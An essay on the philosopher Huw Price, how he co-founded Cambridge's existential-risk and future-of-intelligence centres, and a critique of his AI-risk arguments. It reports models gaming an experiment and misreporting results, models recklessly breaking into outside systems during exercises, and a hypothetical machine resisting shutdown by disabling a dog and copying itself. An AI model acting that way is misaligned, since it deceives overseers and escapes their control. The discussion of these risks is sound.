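# Huw Price on founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and taking AI risk seriously

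## How Price came to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

Huw Price is a philosopher of time, physics and language who held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at the University of Cambridge from 2011 to 2020. In 2012, he, the cosmologist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, proposed a research centre on dangers that could cause human extinction. It became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Price had no training in artificial intelligence. His role was to get people to take the subject seriously, first by bringing the right people together and then by writing a series of essays on why AI is worth worrying about and why people so easily ignore the risk.

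Price came to philosophy from mathematics. In the University of Cambridge's *Tim Crane and Huw Price Interview Transcription*, from early 2012, he attributes the change to the Cambridge philosopher Hugh Mellor, whom he met as an undergraduate in Australia and who later supervised his doctorate. His thesis took a pragmatist approach to probability. A pragmatist, in Price's sense, takes a puzzling notion such as chance or causation and asks what creatures like us use it for, rather than what it is. For example, the pragmatist explains why beings in our situation would talk of past, present and future, and does so without supposing that the universe itself contains a "now". Price's other main interest is the physics of time. His most famous book is *Time's Arrow and Archimedes' Point* (1996), and according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Huw Price*, he directed the Centre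 for Time at the University of Sydney from 2002 to 2012, overlapping with his Cambridge post by some months.

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or end its civilisation, but Price at first used the phrase more narrowly. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) kept it for catastrophic risks that are "our fault", meaning that they arise from human technology. He set aside asteroids and volcanoes because they were fairly well studied and, he thought, fairly minor. Some four or five years later, in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, he used the wider sense and gave a reason for treating such risks separately, which he credited to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. A disease that kills everybody, unlike one that kills 98 percent of humanity, also prevents the many billions of descendants that the surviving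 two percent might have had. Most people see little difference between the two. Price did not want researchers to strictly separate existential risks from merely catastrophic ones, since both raise much the same questions.

Price was drawn in by the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the broad range of abilities that people have. Deep Blue, by contrast, beat the world's best chess player but could not play draughts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued that sufficiently clever machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that did it better than people could build a better machine, which could build a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. In the Templeton interview, Price recounts that somebody had valued the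 economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion, and that Good jokingly valued the first such machine at a million times as much, one "mega-Keynes". Good added that the value might be positive or negative.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

By his own account, Price came to co-found the centre because of a taxi ride he shared with Tallinn in Copenhagen in the summer of 2011. He asked what Tallinn was working on. Tallinn said that he spent a lot of his time trying to improve humanity's odds, and that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he wrote in 2013 that he was struck to hear a level-headed person from the software business treat it as an urgent practical matter.

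Price does not name the occasion, but it was almost certainly a conference on the nature of time that FQxI, an institute for research on foundational questions in physics, held from 27 August to 1 September that year. It began on a ship off Norway and ended in Copenhagen. FQxI lists Price as an organiser, and its provisional programme has him on a panel in Copenhagen on the afternoon of 29 August. Backreaction's *FQXi Conference 2011* (2011), a post on a physics blog, names Tallinn among the people on the trip. However, Price told Crane that the conference took place in September, and only the last day of this one fell in that month.

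Tallinn also put his case to the conference on 30 August, and the same blogger wrote it up the next day. Backreaction's *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011) is friendly but unpersuaded, and the post and its comments contain much of the later debate about AI risk, including the tendency to dismiss it. The blogger expected the road to AI to be much longer than Tallinn did, thought a really intelligent species would see the value of life and leave us alone, and was not sure why anyone should mind if something cleverer took over. Halfway through, the blogger admits, "Ok, I'm not taking this very seriously." Some readers objected in the comments that intelligence does not bring human values with it. They argued that a machine built to make paperclips could become enormously clever and still pursue nothing but paperclips.

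Price was then on his way to Cambridge, where he already knew Rees slightly from the philosophy of cosmology. Rees was Master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society. His book *Our Final Century* (2003) had warned that humanity might destroy itself with technology, and biotechnology worried him most. It occurred to Price that he could be "a kind of catalyst" between the two men and their circles, and he began as soon as he arrived in October 2011.

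The first public result was a lecture by Tallinn at Corpus Christi College on 1 February 2012, hosted by CSaP, the university's Centre for Science and Policy. Every seat was taken. Tallinn described an "intelligence stairway" in which each step is a process that creates something better than itself at steering the future. Self-copying molecules started evolution, evolution produced humans, and human technology then overtook evolution as the main force shaping the planet. AGI would be the next step, and it would overtake humans. *The Intelligence Stairway* (Loveless, 2012), a report for CSaP, gives Tallinn's estimate that some 300 people in the world might be able to create AGI. It also gives his argument that the possibility deserves attention because its probability, though unknown, is above zero. As it stands, that argument is weak, because the probability of nearly anything is above zero.

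Price told Crane that the lecture was "very well received". Memex's *Are we really “evolution’s biggest mistake”?*, a blog post by someone who was there, describes the audience as "intrigued but unconvinced". One questioner was almost derisive about Tallinn citing chess programs and Apple's Siri as signs of progress. A colleague of the blogger's complained afterwards that talk of AGI distracted from the real and urgent danger of badly secured computer systems, an objection that people still make. The blogger was also unconvinced, but later wondered whether people, who readily imagine engineered organisms running out of control, dismiss AGI only because they cannot picture a machine smarter than themselves.

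Tallinn believed that a machine able to rewrite its own code could very quickly cause an ecological catastrophe. Price told Crane, "I'm not at all convinced myself". But he did think that machines in some sense a lot smarter than people would probably arrive within a century or two, and that people should think about them well beforehand.

### A counterweight

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) dates the plans for a centre to conversations in spring 2012, though by his own earlier account he had been working on the idea since the previous autumn. In one of those conversations, he told Rees that people regarded some of the subjects they hoped to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed and said this was why the project mattered, because serious risks might be neglected if they were associated with less reputable subjects.

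From then on the founders had a clear idea of what CSER was for. They would use the reputation of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters as a "reputational counterweight" to help move neglected subjects in from the fringe. A young scientist thinking of working on AI risk has to consider what colleagues will say, but has less to worry about with the Astronomer Royal and a Cambridge professor already in the field. Once people could study these subjects without embarrassment, they could find out which risks needed work and which they could safely leave alone.

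The plan is attractive because nobody has to settle in advance whether AI is dangerous. Its weakness is that it lends the subject prestige before anyone knows whether the subject deserves it, and outsiders may easily mistake a famous university's interest for a finding that the danger is real. Judging by his accounts of the founding, Price has not worried much about this. He thought it far more harmful to dismiss a subject that deserves attention, and he later built a general theory of scientific reputation around that error.

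The University of Cambridge announced the plan on 25 November 2012. The announcement begins with Good's 1965 paper and introduces the founders as a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer. In it, Price concedes that the ideas can sound like science fiction, but says that, to whatever extent the risks are real, it is "an additional danger" if they stay outside serious investigation for such sociological reasons. He suggests there is no better place than Cambridge to give them "academic respectability".

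At this stage CSER was still a proposal. The mission statement that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced describes a "Cambridge Project for Existential Risk" that aimed to establish a centre, and Price's byline in the New York Times two months later called him a co-founder of "the project to establish" one. It had an advisory board and was looking for money. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a case study for the national assessment of British research, gives November 2012 as the founding date, but the earliest start date it lists for anyone hired to work on the subject is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's, in April 2015. The same year, the Templeton World Charity Foundation agreed to give a large grant to a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. One of its five parts dealt with the culture of science, which was Price's own concern. Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then executive director,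 said in the Templeton World Charity Foundation interviews that the grant paid for five postdoctoral researchers and that traditional funders did not easily support work of this kind. Until 2015 CSER seems to have consisted mostly of its founders, its advisers and its name, which was less of a handicap than it sounds because the project meant to work through reputation.

Price has called his role "academic engineering". He builds communities where specialists can work on the problem, and leaves that work to them.

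### Russell's example

Price's new chair was named after Bertrand Russell. In 2013 Price noted that Russell had spent the last years of his life trying to protect humanity from another technological danger, nuclear war. Russell was the first president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Warburton writes that he feared a simple error could trigger a catastrophe and wanted a world government to control the weapons. *A Fair Go*, a University of Cambridge profile from the time of Price's retirement, reports that Price admires this part of Russell's work most.

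The connection to Russell is easy to overstate. The 2013 essay mentions it in one sentence. Price's inaugural lecture as Russell professor, given in the same month as the CSER announcement, began with a famous lecture of Russell's on causation. In 2018 Price gave a public lecture in Canberra about how he had come to help found two Cambridge centres. Its abstract, ANU's *Philosophy, AI, and our Responsibility to the Future*, credits them to the chance meeting in the taxi and doesn't mention Russell. Price seems to have taken from Russell less a doctrine than a sense that a philosopher may use his standing to address a public danger outside his field.

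Price comes closest to drawing a lesson from the nuclear age in the Templeton interview, though he doesn't mention Bertrand Russell. Experts disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, and some thought it was only thirty years away. Price advised asking what we should be doing now if they turned out to be right. He answered that governments and technologists should already be setting up ways to cooperate, so that AGI does not become a "disastrous competitive war game". He thought this was as serious as negotiating the control of nuclear arms, and possibly more so.

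### "Terminator studies"

Press coverage focused on robots. BBC News illustrated *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* with a picture of the Terminator, and The Independent ran Legge's *Will machines kill mankind?* (2012) beneath a photograph of a violin-playing Toyota robot. The phrase "Terminator studies" caught on. Fox News' *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*, which is dated 2015 but is a story The Sun ran at the time, reports that Cambridge is to open a centre for them. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for ‘terminator studies’* (2012), an agency story printed in India on 27 November, credits the Daily Mail. The Sun or the Daily Mail may have coined the phrase, or they may have taken it from another paper.

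The story became less accurate as it spread. The founders listed their concerns as AI, biotechnology and artificial life, nanotechnology, and extreme climate change. The BBC left AI off the list, even though its headline was about robots. The Sun added nuclear war, which Price later said was never a central concern of CSER. Accounts of Tallinn's remark in the taxi also differed. In Price's essay, Tallinn thinks an AI accident is as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. In the university's announcement, he thinks it is more likely, but only "in his pessimistic moments". One headline presented the claim as a general fact: "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer".

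Price gave his reply to the Associated Press on the day of the announcement. *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) quotes him as expecting intelligence to "escape from the constraints of biology" in this century or the next. He said people could then be in the power of machines that bear them no malice but "whose interests don't include us". He compared us to animals that humans have driven towards extinction by using up what they live on, mostly without meaning them harm. The Terminator, by contrast, hunts people deliberately. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess “Terminator” Threat* (2012) attributes very similar remarks to an interview with another agency, AFP, but the sentences match those AP had printed two days before, so there may have been only one interview.

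Price also told AP that AI risk "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern", but that since we know neither how serious the risks are nor when they might arrive, "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". Most of the coverage picked up this claim, and the BBC turned it into a warning against dismissing a robot uprising. Price meant that if you don't know how big a danger is, you are in no position to dismiss it. That sounds right for AI, but the same reasoning would apply to witchcraft, since nobody can say exactly how dangerous that is either. The argument therefore needs some further reason to think that AI is a real possibility, and Price did not give AP one beyond his prediction.

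The science writer Michael Brooks was sceptical of the risk from AI. In his New Statesman column *Waiting for the end of the world*, Brooks (2012) pointed out that engineers had been trying to produce self-aware machines for decades without success, and he found natural disasters much scarier. But his own figures imply that such disasters are unlikely in any given century. He expects a catastrophic supervolcano some time in the next 100,000 years, or roughly one chance in a thousand per century, and an asteroid strike of global significance about twice in a million years, or one chance in five thousand per century. When the Templeton interviewer asked Price about the risk from AI and from synthetic biology, he called it non-negligible in both cases and guessed at "naught to 10 percent". That range includes zero, so it doesn't establish that there is a risk, but anyone who puts the risk from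 AI at even one percent this century has to rank it above the supervolcano. Brooks had a stronger argument when he complained that projects like this one dwell on whatever threatens rich countries. He suggested that the people of Tuvalu, who face rising seas, would draw up a different list.

The most useful response to the ridicule was *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, an Oxford Uehiro Centre blog post by the researcher Anders Sandberg. Sandberg starts from six of the headlines and asks why people laughed. He answers that we decide whether a claim is silly before weighing any evidence, and if we think it is, we stop listening. A claim can seem silly because it sounds absurd or wildly improbable, because believing it would make no practical difference to us, because taking it up would make us look foolish or put us in low-status company, or because it offends against something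 our community holds dear. Only the first of these reasons has anything to do with whether the claim is true. We also come to see an idea as silly if it resembles, or is associated with, something we already find silly.

Sandberg grants that this habit filters out a lot of nonsense. But it works because experience has tuned it to everyday claims, so it is no guide to technologies that nobody has met before. The press makes matters worse because editors want a striking contrast, illustrators use the one picture that everybody knows, newspapers copy each other, and the next journalist forms an impression of the subject from the resulting coverage.

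He also sees the gap in the argument from ignorance, and gives the example of demon summoning, which he agrees is not worth anyone's effort. He proposes that the effort we put into checking a claim should depend on how likely it seemed to begin with, how much it would matter if true, and how much later work the check could save us. He thinks AI passes this test and demon summoning doesn't, partly because people who know the field disagree about the danger of AI. Someone replying beneath the post tries to work out how small a risk would have to be before we could ignore it. With seven billion people alive, a yearly chance of one in seven billion that everyone dies amounts to one expected death a year, so it might seem reasonable to ignore anything smaller, although arguments that count future generations would push the limit far lower. But nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to rule out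 risks that small. An argument that is 99.9 percent certain has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, and it takes three or four independent arguments of that quality to bring the chance that all of them fail down to one in seven billion.

Price's plan for a counterweight relied on Cambridge's staidness to make the threats respectable, but Sandberg thought the story was worth printing because it showed "staid old Cambridge" taking up wild future threats. Sandberg also doubts that it helps to speak only to important people, who he thinks are often more afraid than others of looking foolish. He would rather show good sense and lead readers slowly, through steps that don't seem silly, to a conclusion they would once have laughed at, though he warns that in many cases this may take a lifetime or more. Price had already made a start in an essay with Tallinn a few months before the announcement,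 and he tried again on his own two months after it.

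## The case for concern in the essays of 2012 and 2013

In August 2012, Price and Tallinn published *Artificial intelligence – can we keep it in the box?* in The Conversation, an online magazine in which academics write for the public. They begin by pointing out that we send in robots to deal with suspicious packages, although nearly all of them turn out to be harmless, and ask whether we should be as careful with AI.

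Price and Tallinn first had to show that AI might one day reach human-level intelligence. Sceptics pointed to AI's poor record, including several "AI winters" in which funding and interest declined because researchers had not delivered what they promised. Price and Tallinn reply that people could once have said the same of flying machines. In both cases nature had already shown that the feat was possible, since birds fly and evolution has produced human-level intelligence in a brain that fits inside a skull. Anyone who thinks AI will never get that far needs a reason why human technology can't do what evolution did.

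This is a good argument against "never", but we can't use it to predict when. Someone watching birds in 1500 could not have known whether aeroplanes were four years away or four hundred. Price and Tallinn admit that they can't say how urgent the problem is, because nobody knows exactly what makes human thought different from the machine learning programs of the day. The only date they offer is the middle of this century. By then, according to the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, we might be able to scan a human brain and run a copy of it on a computer.

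They think we are getting closer to human-level AI. Moore's law, the prediction that the computing power on a chip doubles every two years, showed little sign of failing. Computers were also overtaking people at one task after another, including chess, trivia games and driving, though the claim about driving was generous in 2012. Human intelligence stays where it is, so they conclude that "a steeply rising curve and a horizontal line seem destined to intersect!"

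Machines can keep improving without ever reaching human ability, because a rising curve can level off. Suppose that human ability is 100 and machines start at 40. They gain 20 points in the first year, and each later gain is half the one before. The machines go to 60, 70, 75 and 77.5, and they never reach 80. If each gain is instead three quarters of the one before, they go to 60, 75, 86 and 95, and pass 100 in the fifth year. After two years the curves are only five points apart, so it would be hard to tell which one we were on. Moore's law doesn't settle the question, because it describes computing power, and nobody knew how much computing power human-level intelligence requires or what else it requires.

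The same doubt applies to AI in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its own rising curves may turn out to be S-shaped and flatten as extra computing power brings smaller returns. It thinks this is unlikely because nothing it can measure has begun to level off.

Price and Tallinn accept that it would be useful for computers to do most of the tasks on their list. They worry about the tasks that determine how fast technology advances, above all programming. Once computers write better programs than people do, they can write better versions of themselves, and Good's intelligence explosion begins. Progress would then be limited by the speed of computers rather than the speed of human thought. So a machine could be dangerous without being able to do everything a person can, as long as it was good enough at the work that produces better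 machines.

That would be bad for us because, by default, we have no reason to expect machines to value what we value. People value love, happiness and survival because of an evolutionary history that they share with other animals but not with computers. Hostility is an animal emotion too, so we also have no reason to expect machines to hate us, but they might be as indifferent to us as we are to the bugs on a windscreen. Gorillas, like the animals Price later mentioned to the Associated Press, are dying out mostly because of this kind of indifference.

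In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker later complained that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". That is a fair criticism of the Terminator, but Price and Tallinn had already made much the same point. Their gorilla analogy has a different weakness. Gorillas did not design humans, whereas people design AI and can try to build their own values into it. Price and Tallinn recognize this, and say that perhaps the best cause for optimism is that developers are still putting the future of AI together piece by piece. The analogy illustrates how indifferent machines could kill us, but not how likely we are to build them.

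### "The pessimists"

Price and Tallinn attribute some of these claims to "the pessimists", who say that some tasks matter much more than others, doubt that Good's "last invention" is good news, point out that machines lack our evolutionary history, and bring up the gorillas. In their own voice, Price and Tallinn say that human-level AI is probably not out of reach forever, that we can't count on machines to share our values, and that some suspicion is sensible. Attributing claims to the pessimists probably made it easier for them to sign the same essay, since Tallinn was often a pessimist and Price had his doubts. It also let them print the most alarming claims without saying how far they believed them.

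They agree that the pessimists might be wrong. But they think caution would make sense even if we had good reason to believe the risk was very small, and we don't know enough about AI to say even that. They ask only that people stop treating intelligent machines as science fiction and that researchers start working out how to make them safe. The comparison with the package supports this modest request, but it would not support a much bigger one, such as stopping AI research, because bomb squads know from experience that some packages explode and that robots help, and nobody had any such experience with AI.

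### Creatures of the volcano

Price wrote *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* alone, for the New York Times in January 2013, and in it he gives his own view. He claims no great expertise and has not seen a strong case for being "quite as pessimistic" as Tallinn was in the taxi. But he believes there are strong reasons to think that we are nearing the point at which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology, and he sees no compelling grounds for confidence that we will come through it "in reasonable shape".

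His argument rests on three propositions. The first is that the level and shape of human intelligence are largely accidents of biology. A brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on a limited supply of food and survive a mobile life in a dangerous world, and evolution had to make it by modifying what already existed. The second is that this intelligence is more or less who we are, and explains our success. The third is that technology is likely to get us around the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that do what brains do, faster and better.

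Price pictures human intelligence as a volcano, such as Mount Fuji, on which we have lived for hundreds of generations. Its height lets us dominate other species, and we take its height and shape for granted because they have hardly changed in all that time. AI would be "artificial vulcanism", which could reshape our mountain or raise higher ones beside it. This would end business as usual, because it would change what has kept business usual for as long as there have been people. Price can't say who "we" would be afterwards. We might be humans in a world that machines run, humans with artificially extended minds, or no longer human.

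If Price is right about all this, the change would be enormous and hard to predict, but not necessarily bad. A lack of grounds for confidence isn't evidence of danger. Nobody in 1450 could have given compelling grounds for confidence that Europe would come through the invention of printing in reasonable shape. Price answers that this change is unlike earlier ones because it affects the intelligence we used to cope with them. That is a reason to pay attention, but he needs a further reason to expect harm, which he takes from "people who worry about these things".

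Their example is the "dumb optimizer", a machine with a simple goal, such as producing IKEA furniture, that works out that it could produce vastly more by taking over resources that people need to survive. It resembles the paperclip machine that readers of the physics blog had discussed in 2011. Price remarks that nobody expects an automated furniture factory to do philosophy, and asks whether that makes it less dangerous. The word "dumb" is a little misleading because it describes only the goal. The factory would have to be extremely good at planning, since people would try to stop it. Price gives no estimate of how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

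### What intelligence does

Price expected most resistance to the claim that machines will one day match or overtake us. Some critics find the claim unclear because nobody can say what intelligence is. Price gives them a pragmatist's answer: "Don't think about what intelligence is, think about what it does." Human intelligence lets us control our environment much better than any other species can. We can then ask, without using the word "intelligence", whether machines might control it even better. Other critics think that minds and computers differ fundamentally. Price replies that even if computers never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, they may not need to in order to control the planet more effectively than we do.

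This was well received on Less Wrong, a forum whose members had been discussing AI risk for years. In *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* (2013), one reader praises Price for understanding that AI can be dangerous without malice. Another points out that the philosopher David Chalmers had also avoided the word "intelligence". Chalmers's version requires a capacity that amplifies itself. We must be able to create systems that have more of it than we do, and increases in it must go together with changes in something we care about. This preserves the intelligence explosion, which Price's version loses because a machine that is good at controlling its environment isn't necessarily good at designing better machines.

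Price's use of the word "control" is also a problem. He thinks objections to the word are weak, because machines already control things when they drive cars. But his concern has to be about control that people can't take back, and a self-driving car isn't an example of that, because it goes where its passenger wants to go.

His pragmatism does better against a view that the philosopher Luciano Floridi later defended. *Should we be afraid of AI?* grants that machines seem to be getting much better at human jobs, but calls "true AI", the kind in films, "utterly implausible". If Price is right, this is little comfort, because what matters is how many of those jobs machines can do, whether or not they are truly intelligent.

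### Two blows and a seat belt

Price also has a more direct reply for people who take comfort in the specialness of minds or in AI's record of failure. He calls the first half of it, "a little aggressively", the blow to the head. He argues that however evolution made us intelligent, it did so mostly through "the glop inside our skulls", which we can examine. Once we understand it, we will know how to do the same thing artificially, at least in principle. This repeats the argument from birds and brains, and it also gives no date. Price concedes that the task may be beyond us for the foreseeable future, or that biology may already have reached a fundamental maximum. Then he asks whether you would bet your grandchildren on it, a question that concerns what we could lose and doesn't change the odds.

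In the other half of the argument, the "blow from below", Price asks the sceptics how far up the mountain they think AI could get, whether to the level of a fish, say, or an early mammal. Wherever they think it would stop, they have to say what biology does next that no machine could do. Price has no idea what a plausible answer would be.

That is a fair challenge to someone who thinks that minds and machines differ in kind, who should have some idea where the difference arises. It has less force against someone who thinks only that AI is very hard, since the obstacle need not lie at any particular step. Suppose that there are twenty steps from a fish to a human being, and that each takes twice as much work as the one before. No step is impossible, but the last takes more than 500,000 times as much work as the first, and researchers may run out of resources on the way. Evolution completed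 all the steps without foresight, which is some reason to think them achievable, but it had hundreds of millions of years to do so.

Neither blow supports Price's claim that we are "nearing" the great moment. By the end of the essay he claims much less, without remarking on the change. He says only that he sees no good reason to believe that the moment will never come, or that it won't come "in time scales we could reasonably care about". Earlier he mentions a Cambridge zoologist who found AI far-fetched compared with the danger of designer bacteria, but who added that in many areas even experts do little better than chance. If that is true of AI, it weakens the claim that the moment is near as much as the claim that it will never come.

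The essay ends with a comparison of Tallinn's. Most of us think it sensible to wear a seat belt, though accidents are rare and a belt occasionally makes things worse. Yet many people don't wear one in taxis, perhaps because they are optimists, because they think caution isn't cool, or, if they are English enough, because they don't want to hurt the driver's feelings. Price suspects that worrying about catastrophic risk has a similar image problem. He adds that here the driver is a large and badly organised committee, and all the children are in the back. The comparison suits a research centre, which is a cheap precaution. But we know that seat belts work because there have been so many crashes, and in 2013 nobody could say what the equivalent safeguard for AI would be.

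### A reply from someone building AI

Three days later, Eyal Dechter (2013), a researcher who was trying to build AI, replied in *Is AI scary?*, a post on a research blog that Princeton's computer science department now hosts. He wrote that he was "not remotely worried". He had been "toiling away for many months" at an AI algorithm with something evolutionary about it, and he felt that this gave him an informed pessimism about AI's prospects, which he notes Price would call optimism. He took issue with the passage about the blow to the head.

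Dechter had the kind of experience that Price admitted he lacked, and people who have tried to build such systems know better than philosophers how hard it is. But researchers learn mainly about the methods available at the time from many months of toil, and Price was asking about the coming decades. Dechter also reads Price as suggesting that the possible danger makes the subject important whether or not an intelligence explosion is likely enough to deserve study in its own right. The line about the grandchildren can naturally be read that way, but this reading leaves out Price's attempt to show that machines probably will get that far.

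### The essays' predictions in 2026

Price and Tallinn didn't say when computers would program better than people, but they were right that programming would matter more than chess. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent, and that many of its staff judged Claude's code about as good as their own. Google's figure for April 2026 was 75 percent of new code, subject to its engineers' approval (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026).

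AI research does not yet move at machine speed, however. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and people still choose the goals. Writing code is also only part of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do the rest. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on graphics chips to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared their results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. After a correction for slower training, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable achieved no real improvement. Both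 models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both reported their results misleadingly.

Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", although progress has been exceptionally fast. They studied only one task, but the misleading write-ups are directly relevant to what Price and Tallinn expected. As long as people have to check the machines' results, research can't go much faster than they can check them. Anthropic also thinks human review could become the bottleneck.

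The gap may soon close. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The intern is not yet reliable. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at the evaluation group METR found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that such abilities were also getting harder to measure.

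There is now some evidence of indifference without malice as well. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. By its account, the models pursued their task recklessly but showed no sign of any goal beyond it. This is the kind of behaviour Price and Tallinn had in mind, though it was on a far smaller scale and the exercises called for an attack.

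## The Leverhulme Centre and the essay on the "Machinocene"

CSER had only just begun hiring when a second centre grew out of it. On 3 December 2015, Cambridge announced that the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, would give £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, explained that CSER had developed the proposal but CFI would be a separate centre. Price would direct it, with the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Nick Bostrom would lead the work at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell at the University of California, Berkeley.

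CSER's work on AI concerned catastrophes and superintelligence, meaning machines far more intelligent than people. CFI kept long-term safety at its core but also studied the benefits of AI, the philosophical questions it raises, and nearer-term problems such as autonomous weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected CFI to create about ten new postdoctoral jobs, and hoped that talented people could now make lasting careers in the field. Those prospects could reassure young scientists who worried about what colleagues would say, and who had previously had only the example of eminent supporters to rely on.

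A grant of this size from an established charity, three years after the "Terminator studies" headlines, suggests that the founders' plan to make the subject respectable was working. People outside Cambridge also deserve credit. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk put $10 million into research grants. CFI built on the agenda from that conference.

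Stephen Hawking opened the centre on 19 October 2016. He said that history is "mostly the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes the whole speech. Hawking saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. His premise supports only the claim that they can match it. The claim that they can exceed it needs something like Price's point that the birth canal limits the size of human brains but not of computers.

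CFI planned seven projects for its first three years. The university named four of them, on science and value, responsible innovation, the regulation of autonomous weapons, and trust and transparency. The number later rose to ten. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, an account for philosophers of science, mentions others on democracy, on the stories people tell about AI, and on aligning AI with human values. Price calls the projects the "root structure" of a new community, because they drew in researchers from many fields. He was CFI's Academic Director until 2021 and held the same title at CSER for part of that time.

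### One chance

Price's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* appeared in the online magazine Aeon within weeks of the launch. Price expects our grandchildren, or theirs, to live in the "Machinocene", an era when machine intelligence will shape the world as humans do in the Anthropocene.

People have speculated about thinking machines for generations, but Price identifies two new developments. He says researchers have made real progress in understanding how intelligence works, in brains as well as machines. He also says AI has become useful enough to be worth a great deal of money, which attracts investment that "seems bound to continue, and probably accelerate".

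The point about money fills a gap in his 2013 essay, which gave little reason to think that we were nearing a great change. Useful AI earns money, the money pays for better AI, and better AI earns more. Funders deserted AI during its "winters", but customers are less likely to abandon a product that already works. This explains why companies would keep trying to build machines with human-level intelligence, and Price was right that investment would accelerate. It doesn't show that they will succeed, since each improvement might cost more than the last.

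He also writes that most AI specialists think human-level machines will more likely than not arrive this century. In his interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation about a year later, he named one dissenter, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. She sat on CFI's advisory board and thought AGI unlikely even in the next century. Price himself said that we were "nowhere near" it.

Price thinks that whenever the change comes, we have to get it right the first time, because "we're not going to be coming this way again" unless some calamity destroys technological civilisation but leaves survivors to rebuild it.

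But something that happens only once can still leave time for corrections. Britain industrialised once, and it had more than a century to do something about child labour and coal smoke. Price needs a reason to think that mistakes with AI would be permanent. The essay doesn't give one, but the interview does, in an example from Stuart Russell. A clever machine told to keep your kitchen floor clean will disable your dog if the dog is about to pull out its plug, because it can't clean without power. A much cleverer machine in charge of huge infrastructure would have the same reason to find a second power supply or keep copies of itself elsewhere. By the time we noticed we had given it the wrong job, we might not be able to turn it off.

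This would make an early mistake permanent, but only if the machine plans well ahead and puts its task above everything else, including our wish to stop it. Price also thought we might end up with many specialised machines rather than one general intelligence. In that case we would probably get more than one chance.

### A fleet without a destination

Price saw encouraging signs in 2016. Thousands of AI researchers and others had signed an open letter calling for work on safe and beneficial AI, and five large technology companies had formed a Partnership on AI. But he noticed that most of the attention went to safety and to short-term effects, such as those on jobs. He thought this left out something important, which he illustrated with an example of Tallinn's.

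Price compares developing AI to humanity setting off into space in a fleet of giant ships. We would have to make sure that the ships were safe and controllable, and that everyone on board had food and somewhere to live. We would also want to know where we were going. There might be "paradise worlds", but there is a lot of cold, dark space in between. Price thinks we know a few regions to avoid but little else about the map. In the interview, he made the same point using the example of a self-driving car. We want the car to take us safely from A to B, but with AI, he said, "we don't know where B is".

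This goes well beyond Price's earlier essays, which asked how we might avoid disaster. Even if AI does exactly what its owners want and harms nobody by accident, the world could still be much worse than it might have been, and someone who works only on safety could miss this.

Even so, a safe and well-supplied fleet could stop while its passengers discussed where to go. Read this way, the example supports dealing with safety first and the destination later. To show that we should think about both now, Price has to add that we are already moving and that some destinations will soon be out of reach. His point about investment supports this, because companies that need to earn a return can't easily wait. The fleet also has no single captain, since Price says the problem is too big for any one institution, company or nation, but several of each are already steering.

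Price doesn't explain in the essay how to choose a destination. He says that humans have "an obvious common interest in getting it right", which is true of avoiding extinction, since hardly anybody wants to go extinct. The common interest is much less obvious when choosing which paradise to head for, because people disagree about what a paradise would be. He writes of "better" and "best" outcomes without saying better for whom, or who should decide when people disagree.

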